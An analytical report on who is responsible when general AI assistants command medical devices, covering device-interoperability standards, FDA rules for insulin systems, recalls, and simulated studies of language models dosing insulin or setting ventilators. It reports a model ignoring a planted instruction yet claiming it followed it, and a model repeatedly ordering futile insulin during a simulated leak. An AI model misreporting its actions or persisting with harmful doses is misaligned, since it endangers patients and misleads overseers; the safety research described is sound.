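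The ventilator can reject settings outside its technical range. But its lowest setting, 21% oxygen, is the concentration in ordinary air and could kill this patient. The controller therefore needs tighter limits, and a limit on how far it can change the setting at once. The controller's manufacturer should build in general limits and let a doctor set narrower ones for each patient. An order for 45% that passes every check today could still be too low tomorrow if his lungs get worse.

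**Timeliness.** The controller's manufacturer has to make the controller check the age of the blood oxygen reading, because the ventilator may receive only the number 45, without the reading behind it. The ventilator's manufacturer could require the controller to send the reading and its time with each order. It should also make old orders expire, so that the ventilator doesn't carry out an order that a network delay has held up for several minutes. Both checks depend on the devices' clocks agreeing. IHE requires every participant in its profiles to synchronise its clock, and the hospital has to keep the time service running.

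If the monitor stops sending readings, the controller should stop making changes and alert staff. IHE already requires a consumer that disables one of its functions to inform the affected users and record the cause. If the controller disappears from the network, the ventilator has to detect this and respond.

The right response is less obvious than with an opioid pump, because the ventilator can't simply stop supplying oxygen. Staying at 45% may give the patient too little oxygen if his condition worsens. Returning to 60% is probably safer for a short time, but it could be wrong for some patients, and 60% may be out of date after several hours. The two manufacturers need to agree on a fallback setting before anyone uses the devices together. The hospital then has to make sure a nurse responds to the alarm.

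No single party can do all these checks. The ventilator's manufacturer cannot judge whether a change suits the patient, and the controller's manufacturer cannot make the ventilator safe after contact is lost. But the controller's manufacturer has the widest responsibility, because it decided what the system is for and how the readings should affect the treatment.

### An assistant in the controller's place

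Suppose the hospital replaces the controller with company A's general assistant. The ventilator might receive the same order for 45%, in the same format, and the order could be a good one. But in SDC terms, A would now be the manufacturer of the consumer, the party that is supposed to specify what the devices do together, and A has specified nothing about ventilators.

Without that specification, the others can't do their part properly. The ventilator's manufacturer doesn't know which orders to expect or how often. The hospital has no stated target to test the assistant against. Nurses would find it hard to predict the assistant's behaviour, since it might respond differently to the same readings after its instructions are reworded or B's model is updated.

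A controller might meet the standards even if its output varied and nobody could predict each order. For example, a company could build one on a foundation model, declare that it is for adjusting oxygen in adults on ventilators, test it on thousands of simulated patients, publish its error rate, and constrain it with fixed limits. The lack of a declared purpose is a more basic problem than varying output, because without one there is no agreed way to decide which tests are relevant or what counts as an error.

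UL 2800-1 places shared responsibility on organisations that "intend their products to be interoperable" in a medical system. This does not solve the problem, because A can argue, much as it could under device law, that it never intended its assistant to work with ventilators.

Company C, which writes the connector, could take on the role that A does not fill. It could publish the connector as an SDC consumer whose one declared function is to change the oxygen setting of a named ventilator model, within a doctor's limits and only when it has a fresh reading. C could then specify and test the connector as a product, and the assistant would only send it requests.

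This would prevent many errors, but perhaps not the most important one. The connector could check that 45% is in range and that the reading is recent, but not whether lowering the oxygen is right for this patient. To control that risk, C would have to specify how the readings should lead to a decision. C would then have built most of an ordinary closed-loop controller, and the assistant would mainly be a convenient way for staff to talk to it. That may be the safest way to use an assistant here, but it gives up the flexibility that makes a general assistant attractive.

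If a hospital lets the assistant find and combine devices on its own, the roles become harder to assign. IHE's glossary defines a manufacturer as including anyone who assembles a medical electrical system, even if someone else does the work for them. Under this definition, a hospital that told the assistant to connect a monitor and a ventilator could be the manufacturer of the resulting system, though it might not know which devices the assistant had chosen. The definition has no legal force of its own.

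The ventilator's manufacturer could try to prevent this by making the device refuse commands from unapproved consumers. That would stop an assistant from connecting directly, but it might not stop one that used an approved gateway. IHE's specification allows gateways to invoke a device's services for systems outside the SDC network, for example to pause an alarm's sound when a clinician responds. If a gateway could also change the oxygen setting, the ventilator would check the gateway's certificate but might receive no information about the assistant making the request. The gateway's manufacturer would then be answerable as the maker of the consumer, and would need to control who can send requests through it.

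## Insulin pumps that take orders from another company's software

Hospital devices still lack a finished standard for external control, but since 2019 FDA rules have allowed one company's software to command another company's insulin pump. The rules cover automated insulin delivery, in which a sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates the insulin dose and a pump delivers it. More than a million people depend on such systems, according to Marks and colleagues. Early systems came from a single company, and the FDA reviewed each one as a class III device. Developing all three parts has since become too difficult and expensive for one company, and the FDA now reviews the sensor, controller and pump separately, each in class II.

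### The sensor, the pump and the controller

The FDA created each device type in response to a company's De Novo request. Dexcom's sensor came first, in March 2018, followed by Tandem's pump in February 2019 and Tandem's controller that December. Other companies can now use the 510(k) route, but their products must also meet the "special controls", requirements the FDA writes for a specific device type.

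FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical limits on the glucose sensor's errors because another company's software may act on its readings before any human sees them. The manufacturer compares the sensor with laboratory blood tests in a clinical study. More than 87% of all readings must fall within 20% of the laboratory value, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. Some errors must not occur in the study at all. For instance, when the sensor reads above 180 mg/dl, the laboratory value must never be below 70, because a controller acting on that reading would give insulin to someone who urgently needed sugar.

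The pump is an "alternate controller enabled infusion pump", meaning that it can take orders from outside products as well as from its wearer. The controller is an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". It calculates doses from glucose readings and other information, and it can run on a phone or inside the pump. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) and FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) give these two devices most of the duties that concern the connection:

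| Duty under the special controls | Sensor (21 CFR 862.1355) | Pump (21 CFR 880.5730) | Controller (21 CFR 862.1356) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connection | Secure, reliable transmission of readings | Secure pairing | Secure pairing |
| Shared specifications | None | A process for sharing its interface and checking that others use it correctly | The same, plus performance requirements for the sensor, the pump and the phone or other host |
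| Lost connection | No gaps long enough to defeat the connected device's purpose | Safe delivery during and after the loss | Safe treatment during and after the loss |
| Event log | None | Deliveries, commands, faults, alarms and connections | Commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and connections |
| Complaints and incidents | None beyond the general rules | None beyond the general rules | A plan that divides the work among the manufacturers |
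| Software updates | None beyond the general rules | None beyond the general rules | A mechanism for safe updates |

The pump regulation gives "reverting to a pre-programmed, safe drug delivery rate" as an example of how a pump could respond to a lost connection. Suppose a controller on a patient's phone has temporarily raised her background insulin from 1 unit an hour to 2, and then the phone's battery dies. The pump should return to 1 unit an hour rather than continue at 2 all night. Stopping insulin for long would be dangerous because a person with type 1 diabetes needs some all the time, although stopping is usually the safer response for an opioid pump.

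The logs should help investigators identify which product caused a wrong dose. If the controller's log shows an order for 2 units and the pump's log shows a delivery of 6, they can start with the pump. If both logs show 6, the error happened in the controller or before it. But the minimum list of events for the controller's log does not include the glucose reading behind each command. In a case like the bedtime overdose, where the assistant treated an old reading as current, the log might show only that the sensor had lost its connection at some point.

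The regulation also requires the controller's manufacturer to have "a detailed plan and procedure for assigning postmarket responsibilities", agreed with the manufacturers of the connected devices, for incident reports, complaints and investigations. The FDA was concerned that reports might never reach the right manufacturer. For example, a patient whose glucose drops overnight may well phone the company whose name is on the pump, even though the controller set the dose.

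Finally, the controller may take glucose readings only from sensors cleared under the sensor regulation and command only pumps cleared under the pump regulation, unless the FDA accepts another type. If company A wanted its general assistant to become a controller, it could not connect the assistant to just any pump a patient owned.

### How Tidepool Loop can add a new pump

Tidepool, a nonprofit that grew out of work by diabetes patients, obtained clearance in January 2023 for Tidepool Loop, a controller that runs on an iPhone. The app predicts the wearer's glucose up to six hours ahead and can adjust background insulin every five minutes. A clinician prescribes the initial settings, including the largest permitted single dose. If the wearer sets her "glucose safety limit" at 75 mg/dl and the app predicts that she will reach 70 in two hours, it suspends insulin and will not recommend a dose.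 The app can recommend a dose to correct high glucose, but she has to confirm it.

According to the clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces, if no sensor is active, the app stops automatic control and switches to a simple dose calculator. The wearer then has to enter a current glucose value themselves.

Tidepool designed the app to work with more than one pump. It first tested the controller with simulated pumps and sensors that could produce faults on demand, such as a low battery or an empty insulin reservoir. It then planned separate tests for each real product. The FDA reviewed Tidepool's procedure for adding devices, including the criteria a new pump must meet on software, cybersecurity, interoperability, ease of use, labelling and training. If Tidepool follows this procedure, it can add a pump without returning to the FDA or repeating the clinical study. Any change outside the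 procedure that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission.

The pump's manufacturer still needs its own clearance, and it must share its interface specification and agree with Tidepool on who investigates which complaints. Tidepool has to test the two products together and name the pump in its labelling. Neither company has to prove the other's product safe from scratch, because the FDA has already reviewed each one under rules written for devices that connect to each other.

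Tidepool's clinical evidence came from people who had built an earlier version of the app themselves. An observational study followed 872 of them, but only 175 matched the new product's intended users and mostly kept within its stricter settings. The share of time those 175 people spent with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 62% to 70% over the first six months of the study. In the three months before they started, they had 192 severe low glucose events per 100 person-years, and the rate fell to about 42 afterwards.

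The study had no comparison group, and people may start a new system after a bad few months, so some of the improvement could have happened anyway. The participants were also mostly white and highly educated. The FDA cleared the app but was still unsure how it would work for a wider range of patients, and planned to order a study after the app went on sale.

That study had to wait because Tidepool had no pump to sell the app with. According to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*, Medtronic and Tidepool abandoned a joint project, and another pump maker, Insulet, put its resources into its own system. The FDA had approved a way to add pumps but couldn't make pump companies take part.

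### The same algorithm inside the twiist pump

Tidepool's algorithm did reach patients, but inside a pump called twiist. The engineering company DEKA obtained the clearance and Sequel Med Tech sells the system, as MedTech Dive reported. DEKA's controller, DEKA Loop, implements the algorithm in a different programming language. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, DEKA showed that its software would make the same decisions as Tidepool's, rather than repeating the clinical study.

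DEKA began with individual calculations and then simulated patients' days, including meals, exercise and lost sensor signals. In the largest test, it gave both programs about a million random 24-hour sequences of events, and the results were equivalent in 99.76% of them. DEKA reviewed all of the roughly 2,400 days that produced different results and traced the discrepancies to tiny differences in how the two types of hardware handle decimal numbers, which occasionally pushed a value just over or under a fixed threshold.

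DEKA Loop works only with pumps and sensors that DEKA has validated. The clearance summary describes a connection to Dexcom's G6 sensor, and the American Diabetes Association now also lists the FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus and the Eversense 365. Changes to the pump can be reviewed separately. FDA (2026) records show that DEKA submitted one under the pump regulation on 21 May 2026 and received clearance on 17 June. In October, Bellini (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* that the FDA had also cleared twiist for type 2 diabetes.

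Although three organisations contributed to twiist, DEKA applied for clearance of both the pump and its controller. If the algorithm calculates a wrong dose, DEKA can't simply refer the FDA to Tidepool. Company B, which supplies the assistant's foundation model, is in a somewhat similar position to Tidepool, but nobody has taken on DEKA's role for the finished assistant.

Twiist is also a weaker precedent for outside control than its history suggests. Marks and colleagues noted in 2025 that every automated insulin system then on the American market had its controller inside the pump. The sensor is the part that usually comes from another company. A table in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) shows Dexcom sensors working with pumps from Beta Bionics, Insulet and Tandem, each of which uses its own algorithm.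 So the regulations allow a separate app to command another company's pump, but the American patients who had that combination had mostly built it themselves.

### Patients who build their own controller

In a do-it-yourself system, a patient installs open-source software and connects it to a commercial pump and sensor. James, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas Implantables*, point out that the patient then acts as user, system integrator and security administrator at once. No manufacturer tests updates to the software, reports incidents or recalls faulty versions.

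Such a system can still improve treatment. The main evidence is CREATE, a 24-week randomised trial in New Zealand that Burnside, Lewis and colleagues reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). They assigned 44 people to a modified version of AndroidAPS, one of the open-source systems, and 53 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Of the 97 participants, 48 were children aged 7 to 15.

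In the AndroidAPS group, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl rose from 61.2% to 71.2%. In the other group it fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Neither group had any severe low glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. Two people in the AndroidAPS group withdrew because of connection problems.

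James and colleagues overlook the CREATE trial when they state in a table that do-it-yourself systems have no clinical trials. The trial tested one version of the software with one model of pump and one of sensor, all chosen by the researchers, so it is good evidence for that algorithm but weaker evidence for whatever combination a patient assembles at home.

The FDA had warned about such combinations in May 2019. It told patients and clinicians not to use unauthorised diabetes devices, whether alone or with authorised ones, after a patient needed medical treatment for an insulin overdose. The patient's sensor was authorised, but unauthorised software converted its signal into glucose values that were repeatedly too high, and an unauthorised dosing system gave insulin in response. The case resembles the invented overdose because in both, the sensor was certified but a wrong value further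 along the chain led to too much insulin.

Clinicians have to decide what to do for patients who use these systems anyway. James and colleagues compare the advice in several countries. The Australian Diabetes Society draws "red lines" between clinical care and technical support, so a doctor might review glucose data but should leave the software to the patient. Diabetes Canada steers patients towards approved systems while respecting their choice. In Britain, the charity Breakthrough T1D UK wants clinicians to support these patients without taking responsibility for the technology, and a consensus statement in *The British Journal of Diabetes* describes that support as an ethical duty.

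This seems a reasonable way for a diabetes clinic to treat a patient who has connected a general assistant to her pump. Refusing to discuss the connection would probably make her less safe, since she might hide it. But the clinic would know less about the assistant than about AndroidAPS. Do-it-yourself controllers run published code that stays the same until the user updates it, and a trial has tested one of them. No such trial has tested the assistant, and B can change the model overnight.

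Tidepool's history suggests that having a manufacturer matters more than where the code came from. Its chief executive, Howard Look, told T1D Exchange that Tidepool "adopted the DIY loop source code" and brought it into its regulated quality system. Tidepool added tighter limits on the settings, tested the result and accepted the duties of a manufacturer. James and colleagues likewise attribute the problems of home-built systems less to open-source code than to having no one accountable for documentation, versions and evidence.

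### The app that drained Tandem's pumps

A regulated system can also fail in a way that its rules were not written to address. On 12 February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app that displays information from its t:slim X2 pump and gives limited control over it. A software fault could make the app crash, and after iOS restarted it, it crashed again. Each cycle caused extra Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which drained the pump's battery. In some cases, the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

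Tandem started a recall on 18 March and wrote to customers on 26 March, asking them to install a corrected version of the app. At that point the company knew of one injury that had required medical treatment, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) lists 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths by 15 April. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app in the United States, and the FDA placed it in Class I, the most serious category. The first correction didn't fully work, and in August Tandem told users that some batteries were still draining. It released another version on 20 August.

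Tandem was accountable for all of this. The way Apple's operating system behaved was part of the cause, but Tandem made both the app and the pump, so there was no argument about which company should investigate. Tandem could also tell customers which app version they needed and how to look after the battery in the meantime.

The app harmed people without ordering a wrong dose. The pump regulation requires a safe response when communication fails, but here the problem was too much communication. A badly written connector from company C could cause the same fault by polling D's pump for its status every few seconds, even with read-only permission. D might notice more battery complaints, but it would have no list of people who had installed the connector and no way to fix it. If C were instead a volunteer or the patient herself, there might be no company to issue a recall.

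### The complaint that the pathway is slow and costly

Marks and colleagues list twelve problems with the American system for insulin devices. They estimate that an automated system typically takes 5 to 15 years to become widely available, if it doesn't fail first. A changed controller algorithm needs the same clinical evidence as a new one, usually a three-month trial with hundreds of people. They argue that this is why there are no second-generation systems yet. According to Bellini, MiniMed's next-generation algorithm, Vivera, had reached a feasibility trial of 24 adults by October 2026.

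The paper also disputes that the products are interoperable. It calls them merely "compatible" because each pair depends on its own technical work and commercial agreement. A few companies make most of the pumps and sensors and can refuse access to competitors. Tidepool, for example, had trouble finding a pump partner. Several of the paper's contributors work for device companies and have an interest in easier rules, but public records support much of the argument.

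The FDA's review is only part of the delay. Much of the rest goes into trials, engineering and negotiations between companies. The review took 767 days for Tidepool Loop, but about eight months for a controller from the French company Diabeloop, cleared in December 2025 (FDA, 2025), and 27 days for DEKA's pump change. DEKA also avoided a new clinical trial by proving that its software matched Tidepool's, though this worked because it was copying an algorithm rather than improving one.

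Another complaint is that the rules may prove incomplete. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical sensor whose readings contain rapid electronic noise, which the original special controls do not mention. After the sensor gets clearance, the noise turns out to disrupt a controller. Adding even a one-line software filter to remove it could then take considerable regulatory effort. The Tandem recall suggests that such surprises are likely, and a process that slows repairs can itself put patients at risk.

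The paper recommends standards that would let products connect without a separate agreement for each pair, and more use of simulation and real-world data. This would help small companies and suit an assistant that finds devices for itself. But although the agreements slow companies down, companies also use them to settle who investigates a complaint. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is already hard to identify the responsible party when several products interact. If any controller could connect to any pump, a general rule would have to assign that work instead.

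### What a general assistant would need to become a controller

Company A would first have to claim the purpose it now avoids. A controller is a product "intended to automatically calculate drug doses" and command a pump, so A would have to offer the assistant, or at least one function of it, for insulin dosing. It would then need to show the following:

- Clinical data from the people who would use it, with evidence that they can operate it safely and a plan for training them.
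- Specifications for whatever runs the controller. For Tidepool Loop that is an iPhone. For the assistant it would include B's servers, and A would have to show that treatment stays safe when the internet connection fails.
- Secure pairing with cleared pumps and sensors, each of which A has tested and named in the labelling.
- A log of every command and confirmation, a safe way to update the software, and a plan with D and E for handling complaints and incidents.

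If the assistant used C's connector, A would have to test the connector too, because an error in it could change a dose or lose the time of a reading.

The regulation does not rule out machine learning. Mitra and colleagues list an authorised product, d-Nav, that uses it to recommend insulin doses, but they found no machine learning in the automated delivery systems on sale in 2025. A language model would be harder to assess in at least one way. DEKA could trace all of its roughly 2,400 differing simulations to how a processor handles decimals. If A ran the same million days through its assistant twice, the doses might differ between runs for reasons nobody could identify. A could still rely on error rates and fixed limits. But when B replaced the model, A would probably have to repeat much of the testing, unless the FDA had agreed in advance on how to test a new one.

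The assistant's developer could avoid the rules for controllers that command a pump by having the assistant recommend insulin changes without sending them. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* describes a separate class II device type for software that uses glucose data to recommend insulin adjustments, so the assistant would still be a medical device.

A could instead leave the dosing to a certified controller and let the assistant pass on information, such as what the patient is about to eat. This would be much safer than letting the assistant choose doses, but some risk would remain. The special controls restrict where a controller gets its glucose readings, but not where it gets carbohydrate counts. Suppose the patient needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams. If the assistant enters 60 grams for a 20-gram snack, the controller will recommend 4 units too many, the same excess as in the bedtime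 overdose. Tidepool Loop would prompt her to confirm the dose and would cut her background insulin once it predicted a low, but it could not remove the insulin she had already received.

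## Experiments with language-model agents connected to medical devices

No known published study has tested a general assistant operating a certified device on a patient. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical AI agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, past records and small expert evaluations. The experiments closest to the bedtime overdose use simulated pumps and ventilators, or compare a model's choices with what doctors did for past patients. They show what kinds of mistakes language models make when choosing a treatment and whether a device's own limits would stop those mistakes, but they can't show how often an assistant would harm real people.

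### A gateway that never carries out an order

Gerlach and Fischer tested the most cautious arrangement, a gateway between SDC devices and MCP that checks an agent's proposals but never sends commands to the devices.

The gateway starts with a snapshot of each device's description and current values. It presents measurements and alarms as MCP resources, and a few operations from an approved list as MCP tools for checking proposals.

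SDC labels each measurement with a code, and the gateway uses a file to look up a plain name and unit for each code. Code 150456, for example, becomes "heart_rate" in beats per minute. If a code isn't in the file, the gateway marks the measurement as unmapped so that the agent can decline to interpret it rather than guess. The gateway checks the file for duplicates and inconsistent units but not for wrong clinical names. Whoever maintains the file remains responsible for getting those names right.

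The central rule is a no-execution condition. For every request q from an agent and every connected device d, it requires that:

- W(q) = 0, where W(q) is the number of device commands the request triggers
- the state of d after q is the same as the state of d before q

No request from an agent may change a device. The second part of this rule only works as a test under controlled conditions, because a real patient's heart rate can change while the agent is reading it. The software enforces the rule in several places. For instance, it will not load a configuration that allows commands, and the part that communicates with devices can only find them and read their state.

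A proposal to set oxygen to 45% therefore gets only a verdict, even after a human approves it. The gateway ties the proposal to one ventilator, one value, one version of the ventilator's state and an expiry time. In the tests, it rejected proposals based on readings more than 5 seconds old. An approval also fails if the ventilator's state has changed since the agent made the proposal.

### What the gateway tests found

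Gerlach and Fischer used a simulated patient monitor and ventilator. They read all 12 resources and made 7 tool calls, and none of these requests triggered a device command. They then ran 14 event sequences with problems such as missing, invalid, old or out-of-order data, and the gateway handled all of them as intended. In one, it rejected a proposal based on version 1 of a device's state because version 2 had arrived.

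In further tests, the gateway accepted three valid proposals and rejected four faulty ones. Seven approval tests also went as planned, without changing any device. Two proposals were approved, one was denied, three expired and one was left pending.

The gateway worked less completely with separate SDC software. It read all the data, but the file it uses to name measurements covered only 7 of 11 in one set of tests and none of 11 in another, where the example device used generic codes. The gateway left the rest unnamed, which was the safe response. A hospital with equipment from many makers might have to match many measurements to names before an agent could use the data.

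Five language models then attempted 28 tasks three times each. The tasks included finding active alarms, choosing between similar devices, recognising old readings and ignoring a planted instruction. The models passed 414 of 420 attempts, or 98.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B passed every time, while GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS 20B each failed one task on all three attempts. An ordinary program with no language model also passed all 28 tasks, so a hospital that only needs a list of alarms has little reason to use an agent.

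In all six failures, the answer contradicted itself. GPT-OSS correctly wrote that no alarm was active, but set the machine-readable field for an active alarm to "true". Software reading only that field would have got the wrong answer, though a nurse reading the text would not. GPT-4.1 mini ignored the planted instruction but reported in another field that it had followed it.

The connector also affected the score. GPT-4.1 mini passed 63 of 84 attempts with raw device data, 75 with a generic MCP connector and 81 with the gateway's added names. The increase from 75 to 81 came from using the required names for alarms, not from recognising more alarms. Even so, how company C writes a connector can change how well company B's model performs.

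### Duties in the gateway design

Gerlach and Fischer also divide the duties among six parties:

| Party | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Interpret the data and make proposals | No clinical authority and no authority over devices |
| Host, the application that runs the agent | Start and confine the gateway program, and protect passwords and keys | May not bypass the gateway's policy |
| Gateway | Translate data, check proposals, remove secrets and keep an audit record | May not execute anything |
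| Device | Supply its identity and state | Its identifier alone does not prove that it is genuine |
| Clinician | Keep clinical judgement and any future power of approval | None stated |
| Operator | Approve the configuration, protect the host, keys and logs, and secure the audit record | None stated |

These are roles in a software design, not legal duties. In the invented example, company A's app would be the host and C's connector the gateway. The operator would probably be the IT department in a hospital, but a patient at home would have to be both clinician and operator. B's model does the interpreting, but B has no row of its own. The agent can't be held accountable, and the paper accordingly does not treat the model as an accountable part of the safety system.

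The design prevents an agent from changing a device through the gateway, provided that the gateway's code and configuration are sound and the agent cannot bypass it. It does not protect against a hacked host computer, a forged device, a malicious configuration or an authentication failure, nor does it ensure that a proposal suits the patient. A misleading summary can still do harm if a nurse believes it and changes the ventilator by hand.

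Gerlach and Fischer recommend running read-only tests on real SDC networks next, then studying how clinicians handle proposals. Letting the gateway execute commands would be a separate project that would need narrow permissions, proof of who approved each command, and a check afterwards that the device did what it should.

### Models that dose insulin

Other researchers have let models carry out their decisions, but only on simulated patients. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five general models control of a simulated insulin pump. The 212 tasks each covered three days and included skipped meals, exercise, illness, faulty sensors and leaks where the insulin enters the body. The models saw device data but received no reports of meals. They made a decision every hour and up to six extra decisions a day. The simulated pump checked each command against its dose limits and the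 minimum time between doses.

The main comparison was with OpenAPS, an open-source controller that has no language model and made a decision every 15 minutes. The overall score combines time with glucose between 72 and 144 mg/dl (half the score), avoidance of low glucose (35%) and steadiness (15%):

| Controller | Overall score | Time in range | Avoiding lows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 |
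| OpenAPS | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 |

All five models avoided low glucose slightly better than OpenAPS, and Claude Opus 5.5 also kept glucose in range for longer. This is a strong result for models that nobody trained specifically to dose insulin, but some episodes went badly despite the good averages.

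In the worst case that Li and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5.5 treated a simulated teenage girl whose insulin was leaking at the infusion site, so only 15% of it reached her. Her sensor also read too high at times. The model replaced the infusion set after 13 hours, which fixed the leak. The leak returned twice over the next two days, but the model never replaced the set again. Instead, it attributed her high glucose to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept ordering more insulin. The pump delivered 59 of the 60 doses the model requested and rejected one because it came too soon after the previous dose. Her glucose was in range 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. It never went too low, but a real patient who got so little insulin could develop ketoacidosis.

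In another episode, the same model handled a faulty sensor much better than OpenAPS did. The sensor showed about 94 mg/dl when a nine-year-old girl's glucose was dangerously low. The model checked with a blood glucose meter, got a reading of 50 and gave her sugar. She spent 3.5% of the time below 70 mg/dl, compared with 11% under OpenAPS.

The information a model received greatly affected its score. In a separate test with a leaking infusion site, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55 with device data alone and 98 when it also received meal data and written reports of events. Running an automatic controller in the background also helped in two of three cases and made almost no difference in the third. These results support leaving the frequent adjustments to a conventional controller and using the assistant to interpret events in the patient's day.

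Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, trained two small models specifically to dose insulin. A fixed safety layer capped the insulin active in the body and blocked extra doses when glucose was falling quickly towards a low. The better model kept simulated adults' glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl for 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for simulated manual dosing. However, its rate of severe failures (glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dl) was 1.60%, compared with 0.35% for manual dosing. The comparison is uneven because only the manual method received meal information. Sarkar also does not report how often the safety layer was triggered, so these figures are weaker evidence than those of Li and colleagues. They do suggest that severe failures can still occur when a safety layer works as specified.

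Assistants that only give advice make a related mistake. For *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from imaginary parents whose child had high glucose. They counted how often an assistant recommended insulin immediately without adequately warning about insulin still active from earlier doses. The rate was 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 through its API, 58% for the Claude chat product and 98% for ChatGPT. The mistake was very rare when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal. A connector that always tells the assistant how much insulin is still active might therefore prevent many such errors, though the study did not test one.

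### Ventilators, fluids and anaesthesia

Hao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VentAgent*, used GPT-4o mini to set ventilators for 100 virtual patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. The model chose six settings within clinical limits every half hour for a day. In severe cases, the rate of dangerously acidic blood was 37% when the model received a few worked examples, 28% when it reasoned step by step, and 8% under VentAgent, which splits the decision among several specialised copies of the model and has another copy check the work. The rate of overly large breaths fell from 19% with worked examples to 1% under VentAgent.

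All three arrangements used the same model, so the difference came from the software around it. In the invented example, that software is mostly A's. The figures don't show how well clinicians would have done. Hao and colleagues want a human involved in any clinical use, and hardware limits that always override the model.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires repeated decisions about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models on 725 past cases. At each step, the models chose one of five levels of each treatment. By the study's definitions, GPT-4.1 mini overdosed in 2.2% of decisions, Gemini 3 Flash in 2.6% and o3 in 1.6%, compared with 0.2% for the clinicians. Giving the models a program that predicted each patient's response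 made overdosing slightly more common. Adding guideline advice lowered o3's overdose rate to 0.24%. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used a similar grid of treatment levels and included the records of 571 patients at a second hospital, also without treating anyone.

In *AnesTRACE*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded operations to more than 30 models and asked how they would manage the anaesthesia. The leading model made major or critical safety errors in 17.5% of the decisions assessed for safety in multi-step cases, including failing to recommend something important or recommending it too late. About one in twenty of its responses took longer than 74 seconds, compared with the study's standard of 30, and even a sensible order could be out of date by then.

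Some AI systems built for a single medical purpose are closer to use with patients. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for a study in which an AI system recommends ventilator settings for real patients but does not control the ventilator. The researchers compare its recommendations with the settings that staff choose.

### Errors that pass a device's limits

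A device can reject an out-of-range error without information about the patient. For example, 110% oxygen is impossible, and an order for 80 units of insulin may exceed a pump's maximum dose. An in-range error is an order that would suit another patient, or the same patient at another time, but is wrong now, such as 21% oxygen for a patient who needs 60%.

Most of the errors in these experiments were within the permitted range. Wu and colleagues' models could choose only from a fixed grid, so every overdose was a permitted option. Hao and colleagues also limited the ventilator settings in advance. Li and colleagues' simulated pump rejected only one of the girl's 60 doses, so a developer who counted only rejected commands would have missed the problem.

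| Error | Would the device's limits stop it? | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A setting the device can't deliver | Yes | A range check in the connector |
| A dose too soon after the last one | Yes, if the pump enforces a minimum interval | A cap on active insulin |
| An ordinary dose based on an old reading | No | A freshness check before the order |
| More insulin when the real problem is a leak | Usually not | A meter check, or replacing the infusion set |
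| Failing to order something the patient needs | No, because there is no command to reject | An alarm, or a person watching the patient |

Tighter limits would put some mistaken doses out of range. In the invented example, a doctor could set the woman's largest remote dose at 5 units, and the pump would then refuse the order for 6. But if she needs 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, the limit would also block the 6 units she needs for a 60-gram dinner, unless she entered that dose on the pump herself. Even a cap on active insulin depends on accurate records, and during a leak the pump's log includes insulin that never reached the patient.

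The two kinds of error also point to different parties. If a pump delivers more than its own maximum dose, its manufacturer, company D, has to explain why. After an in-range error, D can usually show that the pump did what its certification allows, so investigators have to ask who chose the dose and who should have noticed that it was wrong. They would start with the manufacturer if a certified insulin controller chose the dose, but if A's assistant chose it, the mistake could lie in B's model, A's instructions to the model or the data that C's connector left out.

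Responsibility for the leak is harder still to assign, because the insulin delivery failed first and the model then failed to recognise the fault again. D could be answerable for a defective infusion set without being responsible for two days of pointless doses. Someone would have to be responsible for how the controller responds when a device fails, and a company that never offered its assistant for managing insulin has not accepted that responsibility.

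## Human approval and the responsibility gap

The simplest way to make someone responsible for a general assistant's commands is to have a person approve each one. In the invented example, the woman tapped "approve" before her pump delivered 6 units of insulin, so in one sense she authorised the overdose. Whether she deserves any blame depends on what she could have known and done at that moment.

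### What a real approval needs

A person who approves a command needs the information and the time to judge it. If the woman's screen showed the dose but not the age of the glucose reading used to calculate it, she could have checked the arithmetic and still missed the error. The request also arrived as she was going to sleep.

She has much of the competence she needs, because people with type 1 diabetes work out insulin doses every day. But she may not know how language models go wrong, or that company B has just updated this one. Finally, she needs the power to refuse, which she has because she can decline with one tap and set the dose herself. A nurse is less free to refuse if the hospital has cut staff because it expects an assistant to adjust the pumps.

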